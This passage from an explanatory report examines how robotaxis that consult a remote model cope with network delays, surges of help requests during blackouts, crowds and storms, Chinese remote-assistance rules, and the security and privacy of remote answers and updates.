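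Let r be the share of unusual images that the car recognises and t the share of remote answers that arrive in time. If neither depends on how difficult an image is, then for the two illustrative models

accuracy on unusual images = 59.3% + r × t × 15.2 points

| Unusual images recognised | 95% of answers in time | 60% of answers in time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 73.7% | 68.4% |
| 70% | 69.4% | 65.7% |

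If the car recognises every unusual image and 95% of the remote model's answers arrive in time, it gets nearly the whole benefit of the remote model. If storms or crowds reduce the share of timely answers to 60%, it loses about a third of that benefit. If it also recognises only 70% of the unusual images, it is 6.4 points more accurate than the on-board model alone, less than half the full 15.2-point gain.

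An operator might not notice the problem from its ordinary network statistics. Suppose 1% of images are unusual, and 95% of answers to the rest arrive in time. If only 60% of answers to the unusual images arrive in time, the overall figure is still about 94.7%. Operators should therefore measure network performance separately in bad weather, in crowds and during emergencies.

A car could decide when to send an image to the remote model without relying on its detector. For example, it could send images whenever its wipers are on, the weather service has issued a warning, or the camera and lidar disagree. Under these rules, the car would also send many ordinary images, and would still fail to send some images of strange objects on sunny days.

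### When many cars need help at once

Robotaxis already request help from remote people, rather than from a larger model, when their software is uncertain. Their outages show what can happen when many cars request help at the same time.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. According to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. That number is uncertain because Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) puts Waymo's fleet there at about 1,000. Staff or emergency workers had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and an ambulance was 40 minutes late.

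Waymo's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But they sometimes ask a person to confirm it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that a spike in these requests caused a backlog and delayed the replies. The blackout also disrupted mobile networks, and experts quoted by Axios suspected that some cars had lost contact with the remote staff, though Waymo's account does not mention this.

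Such a backlog can build up quickly. If a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars each ask for help once every two hours and each request takes 30 seconds, about four advisers are busy at any time. If a blackout makes every car ask once every five minutes, the company needs 100 advisers. A data centre might find spare processors faster than a company can find 100 trained people, but the cars would still share the same mobile network. Waymo's remedy included giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively and rely less on remote help.

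Crowds can make driving harder and slow the network at the same time. In August 2023, about ten cars from Cruise, another robotaxi company, blocked two narrow streets in San Francisco. Cruise first said that a large festival had overloaded the wireless network (Fortune, 2023). A few days later, according to KTVU's *Outside Lands not to blame* (2023), Cruise said that a pedestrian had deliberately obstructed the first car. It also said that limited bandwidth had slowed its remote advisers, so the network probably prolonged the blockage even though it did not start it.

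Storms can affect many cars at once too. In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). If each car had asked a remote model for help, the requests would have come from the same area at about the same time.

On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the road in Wuhan, and police blamed a "system failure", according to The Express Tribune (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) says that the cars lost contact with the company's cloud platform, which triggered a safety rule to stop where they were. Other drivers ran into the backs of some of them, and one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. By September, Baidu had not published the specific cause, according to FintecDaily's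 *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). If the cloud explanation is right, the cars' fallback of stopping in the road created a new hazard.

China has since adopted a mandatory safety standard for automated driving, which TechNode says will take effect on 1 July 2027. It covers remote assistance for Level 4 systems, which can drive without a person ready to take over. 凤凰网科技 reports that the June draft required a system to control the car safely on its own when communication is unstable or remote help fails. According to Internet Info Agency (2026), Level 4 systems must manage risks without relying on remote assistance for the driving itself.

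Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026), a law firm's summary of an earlier draft, describes this assistance as coming from humans, so it is unclear how regulators would treat a remote detector. However they treat it, a car whose on-board system can complete the trip or pull over safely would be easier to approve.

### Security and privacy

A remote model gives attackers another way to interfere with a car. If they jam the connection, a car with a good fallback loses only the extra accuracy. Altering the answers could do more damage, because the Berkeley group's 2023 design uses the remote answer instead of the local one whenever it arrives in time. An attacker who tampered with AdaptAV's retraining could put a faulty detector in the car, and it would stay there after the connection ended. Cars therefore need to verify where answers and updates come from,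 and engineers need to test updates before installing them.

Camera footage also shows people, number plates and homes. Zhu and colleagues encrypted it during transmission and in storage. They also recommend confidential virtual machines, which keep data encrypted in memory so that even the cloud provider cannot read it. These measures don't limit what the carmaker does with the footage. The carmaker could delete each image as soon as the remote detector has returned an answer, but retraining requires it to keep footage for longer.
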